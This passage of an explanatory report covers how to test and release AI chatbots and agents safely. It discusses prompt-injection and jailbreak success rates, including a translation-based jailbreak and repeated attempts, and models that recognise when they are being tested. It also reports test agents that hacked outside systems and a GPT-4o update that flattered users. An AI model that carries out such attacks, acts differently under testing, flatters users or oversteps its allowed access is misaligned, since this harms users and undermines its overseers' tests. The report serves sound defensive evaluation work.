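| Saved attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New attacks designed for each model, average of six results | 89% | 42% |
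| The most successful of these, through a calendar entry | 100% | 94.6% |
| The same method, with a warning added to the prompt | 10.8% | 6.2% |

Attackers can practise on the new model, and those who did still nearly always succeeded against the calendar function. The training data had included attacks through email but not through the calendar, so the model had only partly learned to resist attacks in general. A company that had tested only the saved attacks would have missed this and thought the problem mostly solved.

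Greater ability alone didn't make Gemini safer. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions can be easier to attack, because they also follow an attacker's instructions better.

The warning in the last row told the model not to reveal private information. Together with the new training, it worked better than either defence alone. But the warning would be a poor rule for an assistant whose users sometimes want to give a travel agent their passport number, and Shi and colleagues expect it to do worse against more complex attacks. They conclude that training is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend adding system-level defences such as CaMeL.

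Microsoft came to a similar view after testing many of its own products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack a system, developers repair it and testers attack it again. Microsoft used these cycles to make its Phi-3 language models safer. Because a repair can create new risks, the company suggests that continual attack and defence may work better than a single round of red teaming. It doesn't expect to finish the work, so it aims to make a successful attack cost the attacker more than it is worth.

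Microsoft also advises developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output. That assumption supports built-in limits, since nobody can repair every possible output in advance. These lessons come from practitioners' experience and don't include a comparison of products with and without repeated cycles.

### How much harm happens before a repair

A simple sum shows what quick repair can achieve:

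harm = successful attacks per hour × hours until the repair works × harm per attack

Suppose attackers get 40 undeserved refunds of €50 an hour from the shop's bot, and the team takes six hours to notice and fix the problem. The shop loses €12,000 on 240 refunds. Noticing and fixing it in three hours would halve the loss, and so would a design that let only 20 attacks an hour succeed.

The six hours include the time before anyone notices the attack. If the team takes five hours to discover the attack and one hour to repair the filter, cutting the repair to ten minutes prevents about 33 of the 240 refunds, while cutting the discovery time to one hour prevents 160. A team that has automated its releases may therefore gain more from better monitoring than from faster releases.

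A repair also rarely stops every attack. Suppose the new filter cuts successful attacks by a factor of 15, as in Peng and colleagues' test on altered attacks, and the attackers keep trying just as often. About 2.7 attacks an hour would still succeed, or 448 over the next week, which is more than in the original six hours. With a 240-fold cut, as for familiar attacks, the week's total would be 28. The quality of a repair can matter more than its speed, and a team should keep measuring the rate of successful attacks after the first fix.

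### When quick repair is not enough

The calculation depends on when a repair takes effect, and an attack that nobody detects doesn't get repaired. Two successful attacks an hour, which may look harmless next to 40, add up to 4,320 if nobody notices them for 90 days. Attackers who steal addresses have good reason to stay quiet, and customers may never connect the theft with the chatbot. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak after the event, so their results don't apply to attacks it never recognises.

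The sum also misleads when a single success would be a catastrophe. An average of one successful attack a year sounds reassuring for refunds but not for an agent that can delete a hospital's records. In such cases, the company needs to know the chance of at least one success:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In this formula, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, n is the number of attempts, and the attempts are assumed to be independent. If p is 0.2 percent, the average that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for separately protected agents, 1,000 attempts give an 86 percent chance of at least one success. They also calculated that zero successes in 949 attempts are still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4 percent. A real attacker may also use better attacks than those tested.

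Quick repair can also fail when a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download. The company can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the old one or make people use a new filter, so the number of hours in the sum has no limit. CaMeL can't help the company either, because someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can run it without the interpreter. For these models, most of the work has to happen before release, and the company may have to decide not to release the weights. A shop that runs such a model on its own computers is in a better position, because its payment limit still protects its money.

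### Combining the two

A different kind of defence reduces each factor in the calculation. Better-trained models and filters reduce the number of successful attacks. Monitoring and quick repair shorten the time during which attacks work. Limits in ordinary code reduce the harm of each attack. If the bot could pay refunds of €500, 240 successful attacks would cost €120,000. If the shop lowered the limit to €50, stopped nine in ten attacks with a filter and repaired the remaining flaw within two hours, the loss would fall to €400.

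Multiplying the chances that an attack gets past each defence works only if the defences don't share a weakness. The same message may defeat both a filter and a chatbot built on the same language model, so a second model that checks the first is a weaker backup than it may seem. A payment limit doesn't share this weakness, because it applies whatever the message says.

Which strategy comes first should depend on how serious and how reversible a mistake would be. Peng and colleagues themselves doubt that quick repair is enough where one harmful answer can do great damage. A shop can let its bot answer questions about sofas, watch for errors and fix them within the day. But it should set strict limits before letting the bot pay money or read addresses. If no limit can make an action safe enough, the shop shouldn't give the bot the tool for it.

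A quick repair can also lead to a better design. Microsoft's testers found that a video-processing product used an outdated component, which could have let an attacker access internal systems with a crafted file. The developers updated the component to fix the known flaw and isolated it from the network so that the next flaw in it would do less damage. After an undeserved refund, the shop could similarly retrain the filter that afternoon, then change the payment code in the next sprint so that a refund requires a returned parcel.

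## What can stress testing show before a release?

Before a release, a team has to guess what might go wrong and test for it. Teams usually test a machine-learning model on examples set aside at random from the training data, which measures how well the model works in familiar conditions. A stress test uses harder or different conditions, such as blurred pictures or customers from another country.

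### Fifty models with the same score

For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same design, settings and training pictures. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines things like the model's starting weights. The researchers then tested them on ordinary pictures, on badly corrupted versions of those pictures, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

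| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

Most of the drop from 76 to 20 percent on pixelated pictures was common to every copy, as expected from distribution shift. The new finding is that the copies' scores differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 points apart. A copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on the corrupted ones.

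D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. These models can still behave differently outside that test, because the training data doesn't determine which one is right.

They illustrate the problem with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people one patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so the two cases look the same in data from the first weeks. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30 percent of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 15 percent in the second.

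A stress-test result, like a robustness certificate, applies only to the set of weights tested and doesn't carry over to a model retrained with the same code and data. A team can train several copies and release the one that does best under stress. D'Amour and colleagues think choosing this way needn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

The experiment is old, and the classifier was small by current standards. A larger classifier, trained on far more pictures, got 55.5 percent of the pixelated pictures right. Its 30 copies still differed about 20 times as much on pictures with changed contrast as on ordinary ones, so more data and a bigger model didn't remove the problem. The study doesn't show how large the effect is in today's language models.

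### The main kinds of stress test

The online shop could test its customer-service chatbot in the following ways.

| Test | Input | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs | Ordinary questions with typing errors or missing words | Compare the answers with those to the original questions | Accuracy lost at each level of damage |
| Shifted population | Questions from customers in a new country | Score these customers separately | Accuracy for that group |
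| Rule-based check | Pairs of questions that differ in one detail | Check whether the answer changes when it should | Share of pairs that break the rule |
| Load | Ten times the usual number of questions at once | Measure delays and errors | The load at which the service becomes too slow |
| Component failure | Ordinary questions while the order database is off | Read what the bot tells customers | How often it invents an order status |
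| Red teaming | Whatever the testers think of | Try to reach a set goal, such as an undeserved refund | Working attacks and the effort each one took |

New equipment can be enough to shift a population. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. A hospital that buys a new camera would therefore need to use photographs from that camera to test its own copy of the model.

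Testing a group separately also requires enough examples of it. In a similar experiment with ten copies of a model for skin conditions, accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. Chance could explain this for all but one skin type, which had 798 test pictures, and D'Amour and colleagues call even that result exploratory.

Rule-based checks take little effort because nobody needs to know the right answer. The delivery date should stay the same if a customer misspells "parcel", while the answer about returning a sofa should change if the customer bought it 40 days ago instead of ten. A program can write thousands of such pairs of questions from templates.

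D'Amour and colleagues used templates to compare 100 language models that differed only in their random seeds. The models rated how similar two sentences were, and the test replaced "a doctor" with "a man" or "a woman". All the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, but the correlation between their ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A rule-based check can still miss errors. For example, if the rule is that a bot's answer must stay the same when the spelling changes, a bot that gives the same wrong date for every spelling passes.

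Load and component-failure tests come from ordinary software engineering, but when the product contains a language model, testers also have to check the content of its replies. If the database is down, a conventional web page usually shows an error message, whereas a chatbot may produce a plausible but made-up delivery date.

### Turning tests into a release checklist

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) is a checklist that Google engineers based on their experience with many machine-learning systems. It has 28 tests, seven each for data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group scores.

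Suppose the shop has 4 points for data, 5 for the model, 3.5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring. Its score is 1, the lowest of the four, which means on this checklist that its reliability may have serious holes. Automating a monitoring test would raise the score, but adding another model test wouldn't. A score above 3 suits critical systems, and anything above 5 is exceptional.

An automated system uses some of the tests to approve or veto a new model before it reaches users. The checklist suggests setting limits for each important group of cases, such as an error rate below 5 percent and a rise of less than 1 point since the previous version. If the bot's error rate on damaged goods goes from 3 to 4.5 percent, the limit on rises blocks the release. If the rate instead rises from 3 percent by half a point with every weekly release, each rise is small enough to pass, but the fourth release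 reaches 5 percent and the fixed limit blocks it.

Other tests resemble load and component-failure tests. The team checks that training can resume after a crash, that a new model loads on the servers customers use, and that it isn't slower and doesn't need more memory than the previous one. The team also practises rolling back to the previous model so that it is prepared to do so in an emergency. To save time, developers can run a quick version of the whole process on part of the data and run the full version less often.

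Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no single test was used by more than 80 percent of them. One of the least common tests checks whether the data a model receives in use matches its training data, although mismatches had caused problems for many teams. One team realised during the interview that it had no way to notice when predictions were poor in just one country.

The interviews show that a checklist can reveal gaps, but they don't show that teams with higher scores have fewer failures. None of the checklist's 28 tests involves a deliberate attack. The checklist is also written for companies that train their own models, so a company that rents one can't run all the data tests.

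### What a clean result proves

Suppose the shop picks n customer questions at random, and the new model answers all of them without a serious mistake. If each question has the same independent chance p of causing a failure, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with it, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

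(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

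At one minute per answer, a person needs 50 hours to check 3,000 answers and 500 hours to check 30,000. A second language model can grade them faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

The trials also have to be independent. If the shop writes 100 questions and rephrases each one 30 times, it has 3,000 questions but may learn little more than it would from 100. The limit for 100 questions is about 3 percent. The overall limit also does not apply to every group of questions. If only 30 of the 3,000 are about sofas, the failure rate for sofas could be as high as 9.5 percent.

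If one of the 3,000 answers is a failure, the limit rises to about 0.16 percent. The team may fix that answer and get a clean result on the second try, but this doesn't bring the limit back to 0.1 percent. The team changed the model to pass those particular questions, so it needs new ones to test the model again.

### Why the limit does not apply to attackers

The calculation holds only if the questions in the test resemble those the bot will receive, but an attacker looks for the rare message that works. Suppose one message in a million gets an undeserved refund. A random test of 3,000 messages has only a 0.3 percent chance of including such a message, so the bot will almost certainly pass. But an attacker who finds one can send it 1,000 times in a day. The failure rate then depends on how hard attackers search and how often they repeat a success, which a random sample of customers' questions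 doesn't measure.

Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini 2.5 showed that testing with saved attacks doesn't solve this problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences often did much worse against attackers who adapted to them than in their original evaluations.

An adaptive evaluation therefore lets the testers know how the defence works and change their approach after each failure. One successful attack proves to the shop that the defence has a weakness, but if every attack fails, the shop learns only that these testers didn't find one with the time and access they had. A red-teaming report should state who the testers were and how much time and access they had, since an attack success rate means little without those details.

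It also helps to record how much work a successful attack took. If an expert needs a week to obtain a single €50 refund, and the shop would notice the trick after a few uses, most thieves have better options. A week's work would be worthwhile, though, if the same trick revealed every customer's address.

### Tests that lose value through reuse

Developers often compare models on benchmarks, which are public collections of test questions. These questions can end up in the training data of later models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real programming problems from public projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem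 description for some tasks.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting whose name wasn't in the task description. In its reasoning, the model recalled the name and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. Most of the flaws were automated checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every other task would have scored about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so most of the remaining room for improvement consisted of flawed tasks.

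Benchmark questions and answers can leak into a model early in its development. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. Some reproduced complete questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered several scores substantially and changed the ranking. A company that builds on such a model may get a good test score because of the leak, even if its own training data is clean.

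*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) summarises research which found that leaked questions don't always change which model scores highest. Some benchmarks now regularly add new questions so that models are tested on material that hasn't leaked. But a recent publication date doesn't guarantee this, since a new question may closely resemble an old one.

Benchmarks can also become too easy. Armadin, a company that uses AI agents for red teaming, says that with some extra training and human expertise, its agents surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months", according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by The Next Web (2026).

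Replacing a benchmark with a harder one can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request for a harder security benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. The head of the testing company EquiStamp said a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

The shop's private questions also become less reliable with reuse, even if they never leak. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of the bot on the same 1,000 questions and keeps the best. If every version is really 90 percent accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best version will still score about 92 percent by chance. The team can avoid overestimating the bot's accuracy by keeping a second set of questions only for the final decision and replacing that set from time to time.

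### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work and asked which came from tests (413 did) and which from real use (333 did). They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

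This experiment measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. The records of real use came from public sources, so they may not resemble a company's own traffic.

A model's answers don't reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models and found a signal in each that separated test questions from real conversations fairly well. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no hint that it had noticed a test. The signal might partly reflect style, since benchmark questions are written differently from chats.

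Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which altering a model's internal signal of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about a test had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models. These findings are compatible if the internal signal affects behaviour more than the written remark does.

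Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's output referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

More realistic tests can reduce how often models consider that they might be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered this possibility much less often there than in an existing testing tool. The shop can make its tests realistic more easily by reusing past conversations with the customers' details removed. It can also rely on limits that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as the €50 maximum in the payment code.

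### Which tests fit a weekly release?

A team can run many of these tests automatically whenever it changes something. Others take people days or weeks, and they support different decisions.

| Test | When the shop can run it | What a clean result justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Code tests and input checks | Every change | Releasing an ordinary change to the website or payment code |
| Saved questions, rule-based checks and saved attacks | Every change to prompts, tools or weights | Concluding that the known failures it covers haven't returned |
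| Load and component failure | A short version every change, the full version before a busy season | Handling the loads and breakdowns in the test |
| 3,000 new questions, read by people | New weights, with about 50 hours of reading | A limit of about 0.1% on failures in ordinary use |
| Questions from a new group of customers | Before opening the service to them | Opening it, if the sample is large enough |
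| Expert red teaming | New weights, tools or permissions, over days or weeks | Granting access, within limits that hold even if the model fails |

Automated checks catch mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants public, standardised testing tools for use during development. The article is an opinion piece by the head of the company Axiomatic AI and does not compare early and late testing. Breck and colleagues similarly observed that trial releases to a few users caught many faults, but usually long after the engineering decisions that led to them.

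Experts often test models under conditions that customers never see. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models' hacking skills with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. This is a good way to find out what a model can do, but the shop would still have to test its finished product, with the filters on, to learn what a customer could make it do.

Such tests can cause harm. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Taylor mentions reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also hacked outside systems during testing. A shop that hires a red team should therefore give the bot invented customers, a dummy payment account and no way to send messages outside the test.

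The shop doesn't need to repeat the expert test every week if its weekly changes stay within what the experts examined. For example, if they tested a bot that could pay refunds of up to €50, the team can correct the returns policy after running its automated tests. If the team wants to raise the limit to €500 or let the bot change delivery addresses, it should wait for the experts to test that version.

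## Which performance indicators should decide whether a release goes ahead?

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number that an organisation tracks to judge performance and make decisions. After testing a new version, a team has dozens of KPIs, some better than before and some worse. If the team combines them into one score, faster replies can offset a leaked address in the total. It is better to start from the decisions the team has to make and pick indicators for each.

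| Decision | Indicator | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team handle more releases? | Release frequency | Releases per week | Splitting a release in two doubles it |
| | Change failure rate | Releases needing immediate repair ÷ all releases | Trivial releases lower it |
| Does the new version work well enough? | Accuracy by group | Right answers ÷ questions, for each group of customers | Small groups give unreliable figures |
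| | Loss under shift | Accuracy in familiar conditions minus accuracy in new ones | It is also small if the model does badly in both |
| Can it have access to money or data? | Attack success rate | Attack goals achieved ÷ goals tried | It depends heavily on the test procedure |
| | Time to detect and repair | Hours from the first successful attack to a working repair | Attacks that nobody notices don't count |
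| Are the safeguards too strict or slow? | Wrong refusals | Harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests | Test requests may be easier than real ones |
| | Delay | The time within which 95 percent of replies arrive | An average would hide the slowest replies |

Delivery figures are the easiest to improve without improving the product. If five of 100 releases fail, the change failure rate is 5 percent. If the team splits every release in two and five of the 200 fail, the rate falls to 2.5 percent, but customers have seen just as many failures. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, warns that teams will game the numbers if managers turn them into goals, for example by ordering every team to release several times a day by the end of the year. Harvey also says the measures suit any technology, including language models. However, they don't count wrong answers that nobody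 repairs or security flaws that nobody notices.

### What refusal rates leave out

If the online shop's chatbot refuses 5 percent of all messages, it might be stopping every attempted fraud or turning away one honest customer in 20. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures separately how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it gives unsafe answers to harmful ones. A single refusal rate can also make a model look biased even if it treats all groups of people alike. If a test mentions one group mostly in its harmful requests, the model will refuse more often when that group comes up.

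The rates of unsafe answers and wrong refusals can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both rates with and without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its consumer website. With the instructions, unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 3.7 to 1.5 percent, while wrong refusals rose from 0.09 to 0.47 percent. Part of the difference may come from the model's reasoning mode, which was always on in the test with the instructions but not in the test without them.

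A very low rate of wrong refusals in testing may not match what customers experience. In the same tests, Claude Fable 5 without the instructions refused only 0.01 percent of harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis tried Fable 5 before its launch, a weaker model answered about 8 percent of the tasks instead, mostly science questions. These figures can both be right, because Anthropic tested the model without the extra filters it uses in the finished product, and a switch to a weaker model isn't a refusal. The shop should count such switches separately when it tests its own finished product.

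A small rewording can also change whether a model wrongly refuses a request. For example, a bot might accept "cancel my order" and refuse "kill my order". *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most tests of wrong refusals don't measure this because they score each request on its own.

A perfect score may only mean that the test is too easy or too narrow. Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful election-related requests sent as single messages, but it behaved appropriately in only 91 percent of longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushed for more. On a test of social bias, it correctly answered every question whose answer was "unknown". A model that always answered "unknown" would do equally well, so the test also includes questions with a clear answer. Opus 5 got 81.6 percent of those right.

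### How an error budget works

Developers want to release new features, and the engineers who keep a service running want fewer changes. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, the company describes how it settles this argument with an error budget, which is the amount of failure a service may have in a period before its team must stop releasing new features. The product managers set a target, such as 99.9 percent of requests answered successfully. The budget is whatever remains:

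allowed failures = (1 − target) × number of requests

The reliability target is deliberately below 100 percent because extreme reliability is expensive and slows down new features, and most people wouldn't notice it. Someone whose phone works 99 percent of the time can't tell whether a website works 99.99 or 99.999 percent of the time.

Suppose the shop handles 10 million requests a month. A target of 99.9 percent allows 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 failures. By day 20 of a 30-day month, 8,000 requests have failed. Under the simplest version of the rule, the team may keep releasing because 2,000 more failures are allowed.

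However, most of those 2,000 failures are needed for ordinary background errors, which use half of the budget in an example from Google Cloud. At that rate, the shop has about 167 failures a day, or 1,667 over the last ten days, which leaves 333 for mistakes in new releases. A release that broke every request would use those up in about a minute and a half. If only 1 percent of users had the new version, the same mistake could last more than two hours before using them up. At 8,000 failures, the team can therefore still release small changes to a few users at a time, but it should put off risky changes, such as new model weights. Google likewise mentions slowing releases as the budget runs low.

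Once the shop has used all 10,000 failures in its budget, *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) would halt all changes, including changes to data, except for security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. The developers may have to work on reliability in the meantime, depending on what caused the failures. Even if some of the budget remains, when a single incident uses more than 20 percent of it (2,000 failures for the shop), the team must investigate the incident and treat at least one repair of the underlying cause as top priority.

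The length of a release freeze depends on the period over which the team counts outages. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes a freeze that can end when a new month begins, so an outage on the 2nd may stop releases for four weeks and the same outage on the 30th for a day. Google Cloud (2018) recommends a rolling period instead, such as the previous 30 days, which treats both outages alike. It also warns that if developers keep writing features they can't release during a freeze, the changes pile up, and several releases will almost inevitably break when the freeze ends.

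For a chatbot, the harder problem is deciding what counts as a failure. Software can count error messages automatically, but it would count a prompt reply with the wrong delivery date as a success. To budget for wrong answers, the shop therefore needs people to grade a sample. Suppose it allows 1 percent of answers to be wrong, and graders find ten wrong answers in 1,000. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, so the shop may have used half of its budget or nearly twice its budget. A budget for wrong answers therefore needs much larger samples, or a longer period, than one for outages.

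### Harms that need a fixed condition

An error budget works for outages because most failures are similar, and customers can usually try again. Twice as many failures do roughly twice as much harm, so it makes sense to add them up.

Google gives an example where adding up errors fails. A contacts app might sometimes fail to show a profile picture, or it might show one user's private contacts to another. The number of errors could be the same. Engineers would fix the missing pictures while people kept using the app, but Google thinks it would be appropriate to shut down the whole service until the exposure of private contacts is fixed.

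If a 99.9 percent target were the only rule, the shop could send out 10,000 customers' addresses a month and stay within its error budget. Past averages are as poor a guide to deliberate harm as random tests are, because attackers repeat whatever works.

For such harms, the shop needs fixed release conditions that every version must meet, however good its other numbers are. The team should be able to check each condition. For example, an engineer can check that the bot's account has no permission to open other customers' records, and that the payment code rejects refunds above €50. Testing can't show that the bot will never leak an address, since even 3,000 trials without a leak are compatible with a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

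Sometimes a team can't tell whether a version meets a condition. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses this threshold, so it treats Opus 5 as if it does and applies the matching protections. This may cause some unnecessary filtering, but releasing a model that crosses the threshold without those protections could be catastrophic.

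It is better to have a few fixed conditions for release, limited to severe harms, and to allow no exceptions. If a release had to pass 20 independent tests, and each wrongly failed a good version 5 percent of the time, 64 percent of good versions would fail at least one. The team would then spend its time on false alarms, and managers would start granting exceptions.

### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

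A release condition might allow at most 1 percent of attacks to succeed, but the same bot can pass under one test procedure and fail under another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack success rate usually counts goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing website. If a tester makes 50 attempts at one goal and one works, many studies count that goal as a success.

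The number of attempts can therefore decide the result. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which a new jailbreak method scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent, but the researchers had generated 392 answers per goal with the new method and only one with the old. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83 percent on a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, by sending each plain harmful request 50 times. They had set the model's answers to be unusually random, but Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used an ordinary randomness setting and still got harmful answers to about half of their 50 requests when they tried each one 100 times.

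Commercial models show the same effect. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic built with outside partners, attackers had a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0 percent chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. Comparing the 15-attempt figure for Opus 5 with the single-attempt figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0 against 3.1 percent, would hide the tenfold difference between them at 15 attempts.

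A buyer cannot reliably convert the attack success rate for one number of attempts into the rate for another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, the rate would be 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100. The reported rate for 100 is much lower, probably because some of the attackers' goals are far harder to reach than others. The tester therefore has to measure the rate directly for each number of attempts.

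The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translated the answers back into English. The success rate was 96.0 percent when a program counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7 percent for the same attacks when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back. They used only three small models and did not repeat the whole experiment, but a gap of 93 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

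A judge can also be equally accurate on two systems and still favour one of them. Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for tests with one attempt per goal:

expected reported rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

- **a** is the true attack success rate.
- **T** is the share of real successes that the judge recognises.
- **F** is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

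Suppose 50 percent of attacks succeed against each of two systems. For the first system, the judge counts 90 percent of successful attacks and 30 percent of failed attacks as successful, so it reports a success rate of 60 percent. For the second, it counts 76 percent and 16 percent, so it reports 46 percent. The second system looks clearly safer, even though both are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80 percent of the time for each. A team can reduce this problem by having people check some of the judge's decisions for each system separately.

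The choice of attacks also matters. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with injections the attacker could revise over up to 64 attempts.

| Agent's model | Fixed attacks | Revised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

GPT-5.5 looks about four times as secure as Sonnet 5 against fixed attacks, but it is about twice as vulnerable to revised ones. Some of the overall rise in vulnerability comes from the extra attempts alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the revisions added.

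Finally, two tests may use different threat models, which are assumptions about what attackers want and what they can reach. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.57 percent of the time when they only had to change its answer, but 7.90 percent when they had to make the agent change something in an application. Success rates also depend on the product around the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, while 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. A later VentureBeat article reports an attack success rate of 31.5 percent for a browser agent with Opus 4.8, which fell to 0.5 percent with safeguards on.

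The shop can avoid most of these problems when it compares its own versions. It should test the old and new bots with the same goals, attempts, judge and permissions, and let testers develop new attacks on each. A supplier's published rate can help the shop choose which models to test, but it shouldn't be a condition for releasing the shop's own product.

### How good numbers led OpenAI to release a flattering model

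On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI explained on 2 May how the update had passed its checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the update with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery, which OpenAI calls sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk before, but the release process had no test for it.

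OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease and finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days. It reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

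Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Thumbs-up ratings are a reasonable sign that an answer helped, but the update also used them in training, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general pattern, in which a model learns to exploit quirks in its raters instead of giving better answers.

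OpenAI's A/B tests also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product. The company therefore relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to check it. If approval was a misleading guide in training, it was likely to mislead the company in the A/B tests in the same way. A release test should therefore include something the team did not train the model for.

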